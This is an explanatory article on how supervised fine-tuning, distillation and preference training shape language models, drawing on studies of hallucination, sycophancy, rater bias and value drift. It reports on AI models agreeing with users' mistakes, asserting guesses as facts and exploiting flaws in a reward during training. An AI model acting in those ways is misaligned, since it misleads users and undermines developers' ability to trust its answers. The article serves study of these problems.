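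In one example, a user asks how one type of reinforcement-learning algorithm, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy both answered with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the field would struggle to tell which was more accurate, and a confident tone can mislead raters. The team had already removed programming questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

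On RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how often models produce offensive text, the copies were also much less toxic than the models they started from, and their toxicity fell further with more imitation data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be harmless, and the copies acquired part of this behaviour without any human judgments of their own. A model can learn to decline requests, as it can learn to write lists, without learning new facts.

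### How a correct answer can teach guessing

The AI news site The Decoder reported on a 2023 talk in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that such training could make a model less truthful even when every demonstration is true. Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows teaches it to report what it knows, but fine-tuning on facts it doesn't know teaches it to assert answers without knowing them, and so to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts.

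One of Schulman's examples is the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", with the correct answer "Solo". Take two models that differ only in whether they know this. At first each replies "I don't know" 60% of the time and names a film the other 40%. When the informed model names a film, it picks *Solo* 95% of the time. The uninformed model picks it 2% of the time. The probability of the demonstrated answer is

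$$P(\text{Solo}) = a \times k,$$

where $a$ is the probability of naming a film at all and $k$ is the probability that the film is the right one. The loss is $-\log a - \log k$. If a model stops saying "I don't know", $a$ rises from 0.4 to 1 and the loss falls by $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. The fall is exactly the same for both models. But afterwards the informed model is right 95% of the time, and the uninformed one makes up an answer 98% of the time.

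The uninformed model could also reduce its loss by memorising the title, which would raise $k$. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that this does no harm but achieves little, because developers want the model to handle questions outside its training data. Only the habit of answering can carry over to new questions. The demonstration is consistent with an honest rule of answering when the model has the information, but only for the informed model.

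An accuracy check would approve "Solo" as a demonstration for both models. Whether it teaches honesty or guessing depends on whether the student knows the answer, which the demonstration's writer usually can't see. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more. Goldberg adds the opposite risk, that a student learns to withhold something it knows when the teacher declines a question the student could have answered.

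Leo Gao had described the same problem in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and applied it to questions that a model ought to ask. Suppose a pharmacist can see each customer's records on her screen, so she never asks what tablets they take. Of the customers who ask about ibuprofen, she correctly warns 70% and correctly reassures 30%. The developer records the conversations but not the screen. A perfect copy also warns 70% of customers and reassures 30%, but it can't tell who needs the warning. It gives the wrong answer to 42% of them (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), in her confident tone and without asking any questions. The theoretical guarantee for close copies doesn't help here, because it assumes that the prompt and the answer alone determine the score.

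Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning because it can penalise made-up answers. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a lower one for "I don't know" and a heavy penalty for an error. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $4p - 3$ for answering, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. Human approval is a much less accurate measure of correctness. Schulman acknowledged that RLHF rewards what people find convincing, and that labellers often lack the information to check a claim.

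A reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's SFT models had invented facts less often than InstructGPT. But in those tests the models were supposed to answer from the prompt. Schulman's argument is about questions that a model has to answer from memory, so the results don't show whether he is right.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when correct demonstrations contain facts new to the model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people, places and works, such as where a town is. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers for each question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and divided the known facts by how reliably the model produced them.

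The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It did best on the test questions when training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to the test results.

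With longer training, the model learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly as it did. Learning unknown facts that made up 10% of the training set lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. The table compares training sets drawn from a single category. The overall scores are low because more than a third of the facts in the question collection were unknown to the model.

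| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over correct answers that it hadn't known, the model got nearly half of the facts it had known well wrong. It also got worse at kinds of question absent from the training data. Learning unknown locations, for example, could make it worse at naming founders. The model did best when trained on facts that it had previously got right only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence against the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the choice of examples affected how well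 the model used its knowledge, not only its style.

Another experiment replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the original model answered every test question and got 43% right. The retrained model answered 59% of them and got 62% of those right, so wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. A user who can't check the answers would probably prefer the retrained model, even though its overall accuracy is lower.

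These results all came from one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In their main setting, fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts reduced accuracy on other well-known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy held steady when the unknown facts were left out.

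Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether Schulman's mechanism explains the loss. If the model is learning a general habit of guessing, any unknown fact should do similar damage. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Training on the codes never lowered it by more than 4 points, although the model learned them just as completely. The loss also grew steadily as the invented names came closer to real ones in the model's internal representations. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored in the network.

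This weakens Schulman's account of one kind of error but does not refute his argument. In the experiment with codes, an answer counted as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that the model could never answer, where the honest reply is "I don't know". A habit of guessing would have little effect on answers that the model knows well, so this experiment was unlikely to reveal it. The relabelling experiment is more relevant, and it shows that the demonstrations strongly influence whether a model abstains.

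Interference was also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on known facts, saved a copy and then penalised later versions for departing from that copy's predictions, much as RLHF penalises drift from the SFT model. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and the drop in performance on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. In a separate test they updated only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned to answer in the required form but picked up just 1% of the new facts, so manner and knowledge can be separated inside the network too.

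The same team also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of answers written by an OpenAI model. After ordinary SFT, a judge model preferred 50.5% of its answers, up from 38.8%, but its accuracy on a set of held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% by the end of training. This is a mild version of what Gudibande and colleagues had found three years earlier. With the penalty, the judge preferred 52.3% of the answers and accuracy rose to 85.2%, so training can raise approval without lowering accuracy.

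### Copying worked reasoning

The broader 2023 claim that copying a stronger model does little to improve a model's abilities no longer holds for mathematics and code. The best-known counterexample comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a large model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers that a program could check. The model learned to write long chains of reasoning in which it tested and revised its steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left out human demonstrations at this stage because its researchers thought these would limit the model's performance.

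After further training had made its large model's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek used that model to curate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned smaller public models on them using only SFT. These students outperformed the original developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the two largest students also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in coding and mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports AIME 2024 scores of 55.5% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 69.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Newer models have scored higher, but the 7-billion-parameter student was no larger than the LLaMA model that had gained nothing from ChatGPT's conversations.

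DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on small models, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the distilled students did better. A small model may rarely solve a hard problem by itself, which leaves little to reward, whereas a demonstration shows it a complete solution. Imitation worked better for these students, but the ability they copied came from the teacher's reinforcement learning.

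Several conditions had changed since 2023, and probably the most important is that the demonstrations contained the reasoning as well as the result. For example, if a demonstration of adding the odd numbers from 1 to 199 says only "10,000", a student that can't do the sum in one step can memorise the number or learn to guess a round one. A worked solution pairs 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, counts 50 pairs and multiplies 50 by 200. The student can already do each of these steps, and the method applies to other sums. A fact such as the title of the film about Han Solo can't be worked out in steps like these.

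Checking the answers also matters. DeepSeek's teacher had learned from rewards for correct answers, and the company prepared fine-tuning data with rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping only the acceptable ones. The ShareGPT conversations were just those that people had chosen to post. DeepSeek's students also started from better pre-trained models, which Gudibande and colleagues had identified as the most promising way to improve.

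Finally, the training data resembled the tests. DeepSeek's student models were trained on mathematics and then tested on it, just as the LLaMA models improved on Natural Questions after training on similar questions. The newer results can therefore be seen as extending a success from the 2023 paper as much as overturning its failures. None of these experiments changed one condition at a time, so they can't show how much each condition contributed.

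### Letting the teacher grade the student's work

As a student model improves, each further gain from copying a teacher's fixed solutions requires many more of them. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 worked solutions, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. The lab estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about two million solutions. One reason is that the student doesn't learn from the teacher's solutions how to recover from its own mistakes, so its errors compound.

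On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts. The student writes a solution, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in it. Each token then incurs a penalty of

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The words that began this line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The final answer was wrong but was not penalized, because it followed naturally from the text before it.

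With this method the lab's student went from 60% to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The developers of the Qwen3 models had reported a similar comparison, in which a student that started at 55.0% reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours of processor time with reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 hours with on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way. It also finds that the method works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student hasn't already seen in training. The penalty measures similarity to the teacher, not correctness, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

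### Facts and open-ended requests

For factual knowledge, much of the 2023 conclusion stands. A modest set of a stronger model's answers can't transfer what that model knows, because each demonstration supplies only the facts it contains. The experiments with unknown facts correct the conclusion in one respect, since they show that models can learn thousands of new facts from fine-tuning and keep most of the old ones if developers limit the drift. But learning the capital of one district doesn't help a student model know the capital of the next, and reasoning can't produce an answer that isn't derivable from what the student knows. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same point about a company's internal documents, whose contents a model of any size can only guess if it has never seen them.

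Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of success on open-ended requests, which have no final answer for a program to check. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, trained only on checkable answers, was weak at writing and general questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. To correct this, the company added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with demonstrations of other kinds of task. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model being trained began to exploit flaws in the reward.

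Student models can copy the results of such training, as the LLaMA models copied ChatGPT's tone and refusals. But when a user asks for advice, a fluent and well-organised answer may still be based on a guess, for example about ibuprofen, and the people who rate it may not notice.

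## Studies of what people reward when they choose between answers

Preference training can reward accuracy only if the people who compare answers reward it. Three studies tested whether they do. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, 2023) asked crowdworkers to score answers and look for errors in them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) had people choose between an answer that corrected a user's mistake and one that endorsed it. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (*Fool Me, Fool Me*, 2024) told people in advance that one of two answers was false.

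An answer can be true or false, and people can choose it or reject it. The studies found examples of all four combinations.

| | Chosen or scored higher | Rejected or scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers usually chose a correction when it explained the user's mistake. | Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model scored a one-line correction below a persuasive falsehood 95% of the time. |
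| **False** | Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found that people chose a falsehood over an admission of ignorance 273 times out of 400. | Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave lower scores to answers with factual errors, but penalised refusals far more. |

### Factual errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues used prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for ten kinds of error. Another group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreported information from the prompt lowered it much less.

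Raters can't penalise an error they don't notice, so the team also tested how an answer's style affects what people notice. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or in a cautious and uncertain way. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

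| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, but the true order was the reverse. A developer who relied on their counts would therefore have picked the least accurate of the three tones. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't mislead the crowdworkers in the same way, since their error counts barely changed with it.

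The crowdworkers were instructed to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair of answers for seven kinds of error. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay came to over £13 an hour.

The crowdworkers' general impressions of an answer also affected their judgments. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. They rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement less true.

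The comparison between tones is less certain than the gap between crowdworkers and researchers. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error. If they divided these evenly among the five styles, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. They also designed the experiment, so they weren't neutral judges. Still, they would have had to make many mistakes to find eleven times as many errors in the assertive answers as the crowdworkers did.

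Answers that people rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assured. The experiment can't show what training on such ratings does to a model, but Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

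### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or of their interests. Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, for example, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To find out whether human judgments encourage this behaviour, they collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prepared three kinds of reply:

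- A bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- A helpful correction, which explains why the user is wrong.
- A sycophantic reply, which argues persuasively that the user is right.

Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the helpful correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 was most likely to call true, it scored the sycophantic reply above the helpful correction 45% of the time.

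The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a bare correction gives no reasons and a reader might reasonably prefer a full paragraph. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, because both replies make an argument. But the sycophantic reply still had an advantage, because it was the version, out of 4,096 generated, that another reward model scored highest.

Five crowdworkers then compared the helpful correction with the sycophantic reply for each misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs. The experiment therefore tested how well outsiders can tell a sound argument from a persuasive false one without help, not how people react when an assistant contradicts them. The researchers expected outsiders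 to be more reliable than the people being contradicted.

Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". Sharma and colleagues accept that some of their items may be true, so a few of the choices they counted as mistakes at that level may not have been mistakes.

### Choosing an answer known to be false

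Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues showed people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model had no information about. In one reply, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know, and in the other it gave a false answer. The instructions described both replies this way before people chose. In Experiment C, people chose the false answer 247 times out of 355, and ignorance that it was false can't easily explain this result.

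In Experiment D, participants had to say after each choice whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true. To give them a reason to pay attention, a wrong answer led to a 30-second wait. They still chose the falsehood 273 times out of 400 (68%), and they judged the sentence correctly after 85% of those choices. Yet they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at an average of 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of it providing information "even if it is incorrect" at 1.25.

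One explanation is that the choice had no consequences for participants. They hadn't asked the questions and weren't going to act on the answers, so they may have picked the reply that looked more like an answer. People who needed the information might choose differently.

The result also depends heavily on who took part. The 400 choices came from only 80 people, recruited through the website Mechanical Turk. Participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with about 15% for the much smaller group with other levels of education. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern, so the overall rate of 68% is a poor estimate for people in general.

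The true reply in this experiment was also useless to anyone who wanted the information. The study shows that some people will reward an answer they know is false over an honest "I don't know", but not that they would reward it over a true answer that helps. In the ibuprofen example, the closest comparison would be between the false reassurance in D and a reply that said only "I can't advise on that".

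### Length and agreement in larger datasets

Researchers have since looked for similar tendencies in large collections of ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first said what mattered to them in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. The survey didn't ask how much the length of an answer mattered to them.

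Of the twelve text features the team measured, length still had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Relevance to the prompt was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher, and lists and headings with one 1.9 points higher. The language of refusals and disclaimers was associated with a rating 2.1 points lower.

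A preference for length can be reasonable. The median answer had only 57 words, so longer ones may often have been more useful. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Length also explained about a third of the gain in OpenAI's experiment with Reddit summaries.

Participants who said they cared more about an attribute still gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on the matching text measure. One likely reason is that people judge qualities such as factual content from cues such as length. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone can sincerely value accuracy and still reward length. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were true, so they can't say how often this leads people to choose a false one.

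Newer work narrows the earlier account of how people reward agreement. In the earlier study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

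The problem with this measure is that an assistant should agree with users who are right, such as someone who writes that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed whether each user's claim was valid before counting agreement with it as sycophancy. They used a language model to grade answers in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where users of a public website vote between models) and Community Alignment (which has annotators from five countries).

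The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claim about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

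In all three datasets, both answers most often agreed with the user equally. Where people did favour agreement, the agreement was often appropriate. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to the task, since website visitors may vote for whatever they personally like, while paid annotators may apply a broader standard.

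These results count against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. They don't show that the datasets are safe to train on, because the team trained no models on them. If agreeing with valid claims earns a high score in thousands of examples, a reward model might learn to reward agreement with invalid claims too. The grading also relies on a language model to classify claims as valid or invalid, although it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items.

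### Reward models and judge models that exaggerate

A slight tendency in human choices can become a strong one in a model trained on them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewrites, the comparison excluded the effects of rewriting itself. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes on each pair.

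Four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Some disagreement is expected when two answers have nearly the same content, but the reward models also tended to choose the answer with more of the tested feature. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with the models' choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12).

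This may have come from the training data, where people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. That is a small majority, and jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. A reward model has no direct measure of those reasons, so it may learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

The four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. The judge models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o was also the judge in several of the experiments that compared SFT with other training methods, which is a further reason to treat those win rates with caution.

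Judge models can also do better than people. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play the participants in Experiment D, it chose the honest admission of ignorance 87% of the time, while the real participants chose it 32% of the time.

A model's sycophancy depends partly on what developers ask a judge to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. They then had a language model write scoring instructions for these values. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for a model trained on instructions that favoured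 the opposite values. The difference was small given that the team chose the values to produce it, but it went in the same direction for all 20.

### When raters disagree

So far, "what people prefer" has meant the choice of a majority. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, labelers agreed with each other only about three times in four. If every comparison were equally divisive and a share *p* of people favoured the more popular answer, two random people would agree with probability

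$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.75 gives a *p* of about 0.85, so agreement three times in four corresponds to a split of about 85 to 15.

A single reward model turns that split into a difference between two scores. If 85% of choices favour C, which asks about the user's tablets, over B, the textbook page, the Bradley-Terry formula scores C about 1.7 points higher. The difference is the same whether every rater picks B 15% of the time or 15% of raters are pharmacology students who always want B. Averaging is sensible in the first case, where the disagreement is noise, but in the second a group of people consistently wants something else, and the reward model cannot represent them.

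Reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's preference. If the SFT model writes B and C equally often and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.5, the best policy writes C about 97% of the time, so the students get the answer they want about 3% of the time. A model that imitated a balanced set of demonstrations would give them that answer half the time, but it would serve everyone else worse.

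Personalised training tries to avoid this by learning what each user rewards. Chen and colleagues found that people differ in stable ways, especially in how they weigh length. On a common scale, the average weight people gave to length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers.

Identifying those people is much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations each. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

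Personal information did little to improve predictions of people's choices. A model of the average participant ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information, including what people had written about earlier answers, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant raised it by 1.11. Adding demographic details made the predictions worse.

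Chen and colleagues also describe PRISM-X, a follow-up in which Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of the same people two years later. Fine-tuning models on one person's choices worked only marginally better than fine-tuning them on everyone's. Individual fine-tuning might do better with longer histories, since both studies had little data on each person.

A cheaper way to personalise an assistant is to put a description of the user in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with invented users on 14 models. Adding a matching profile just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. The experiment involved no personalised training, but it shows that information about a user can make a model more likely to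 agree when it should disagree.

### How a better optimiser can lower accuracy

The ibuprofen example shows how these errors affect training. Suppose an SFT model gives the correct answer C 90% of the time and the false reassurance D 10% of the time. The raters can't check the facts and find D comforting, so they choose it over C in 60% of comparisons. The reward model accordingly gives D a lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy has

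$$\frac{P(D)}{P(C)} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With a smaller $\beta$, training optimizes more strongly for the reward. The win rate in the table is how often the same raters would choose the trained model's answer over the SFT model's, with ties split evenly.

| Training | Writes D | Accuracy | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 14% | 86% | 50.4% |
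| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 51.0% |
| $\beta$ = 0.2 | 46% | 54% | 53.6% |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 57.6% |

The raters would count every step down the table as a success. The reward model also represents their choices perfectly, so making it more faithful would not help. Plain imitation would have left the model wrong 10% of the time, however long the developer trained it.

This happens only where raters favour the false answer more than half the time. If they chose C in 60% of comparisons, the same training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would reduce D to about 0.2%. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write sycophantic replies and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 4,096. Stronger selection made the chosen replies more truthful on average, as one would expect if the reward model usually scores truthful replies higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75%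 of the selected replies were still sycophantic, while always picking a truthful reply when there was one would have left about 25%. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage, so imitation had probably contributed too.

Training could make raters choose correctly more than half the time. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of trained and well-motivated raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgments of each answer, but they tested neither. Adding votes helps only if each rater is more likely than not to be right. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of wrongly choosing D, the majority chooses it 68% of the time.

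Fact-checking aids have a mixed record. Crowdworkers who were allowed to search the web still missed errors, probably because they had so little time. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tried labelling true and false statements within the answers. People preferred the unlabelled version 60% of the time, but when they had to judge a statement afterwards, their choices were split almost evenly. Those who chose the labels then judged 74% of statements correctly, compared with 70% for those who chose the unlabelled version, a difference that could be due to chance. Such labels may work better for paid raters who are instructed to use them, but the experiment didn't test this.

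A separate accuracy score is a more direct remedy. The developer subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ points from any answer that a checker marks as false. If the checker marks D as false with probability $h$ and wrongly marks C with probability $f$, C comes out ahead on average when

$$\lambda\,(h - f) > 0.41.$$

If a pharmacist catches D 90% of the time and never objects to C, a penalty of half a point is enough. With a checker who catches D only 9% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than 4.5 points. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers might do even worse, since they marked more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones. If they objected to C more often than to D, $h - f$ would be negative, and a larger penalty would push the model further towards D. The accuracy score therefore has to come from people or tools that can recognise the error.

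Developers can also correct the reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful replies before the conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The model then selected truthful replies more often, though still less often than the ideal judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer always had added jargon, vagueness or another such feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because they had already favored flattery less than people did.

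None of these accuracy measures can replace the preference score, since even a perfect checker would leave A, B and C level.

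## Experiments on teaching values by example

A model can learn to ask which medications a user takes without acquiring the concern for safety that motivates the question. Researchers therefore have to test a model in situations very different from those in its training data to find out whether examples of good conduct teach values.

### How fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Imitation strongly affects the opinions that a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four small models at regular points in training and asked each copy the same 550 questions. They took the questions from PRISM, with fifty on each of eleven topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They used questions of opinion, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and not questions with a factual answer, as one about the current immigration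 rate would have.

Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities for each topic. If the average for "neutral" rises from 0.30 to 0.68 during a stage of training, that stage has caused a drift of 0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

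The SFT experiments used two datasets that were not designed to teach opinions. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains short tasks with answers by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutrality of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters by 0.38, and neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged and raised its support by 0.15. The models had picked up the most common stance in their training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The quick change with WildChat fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mostly selects a manner of responding that the model already has.

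However, a model's stance on a topic is an incomplete measure of its values. Bhatia and colleagues classed 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations as refusals and 38% as balanced discussion. A model that has learned to avoid awkward subjects therefore counts as neutral on immigration, regardless of what it would do if a user asked it to draft an immigration policy.

The team then continued training on preference data with PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). The data came from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated the answers. The researchers report "minimal to no" drift, but some of their own figures seem to show more. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had, and support for action on climate change by 0.27. The changes on abortion were 0.13 or less.

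They attribute the small drifts to the datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers seldom take different sides. The answers differ mainly in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contain little information about values. To test this, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always chosen, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows how far the average probability of the chosen stance moved in the Llama model trained on WildChat.

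| Method | Immigration: support chosen | Immigration: opposition chosen | Abortion: support chosen | Abortion: opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
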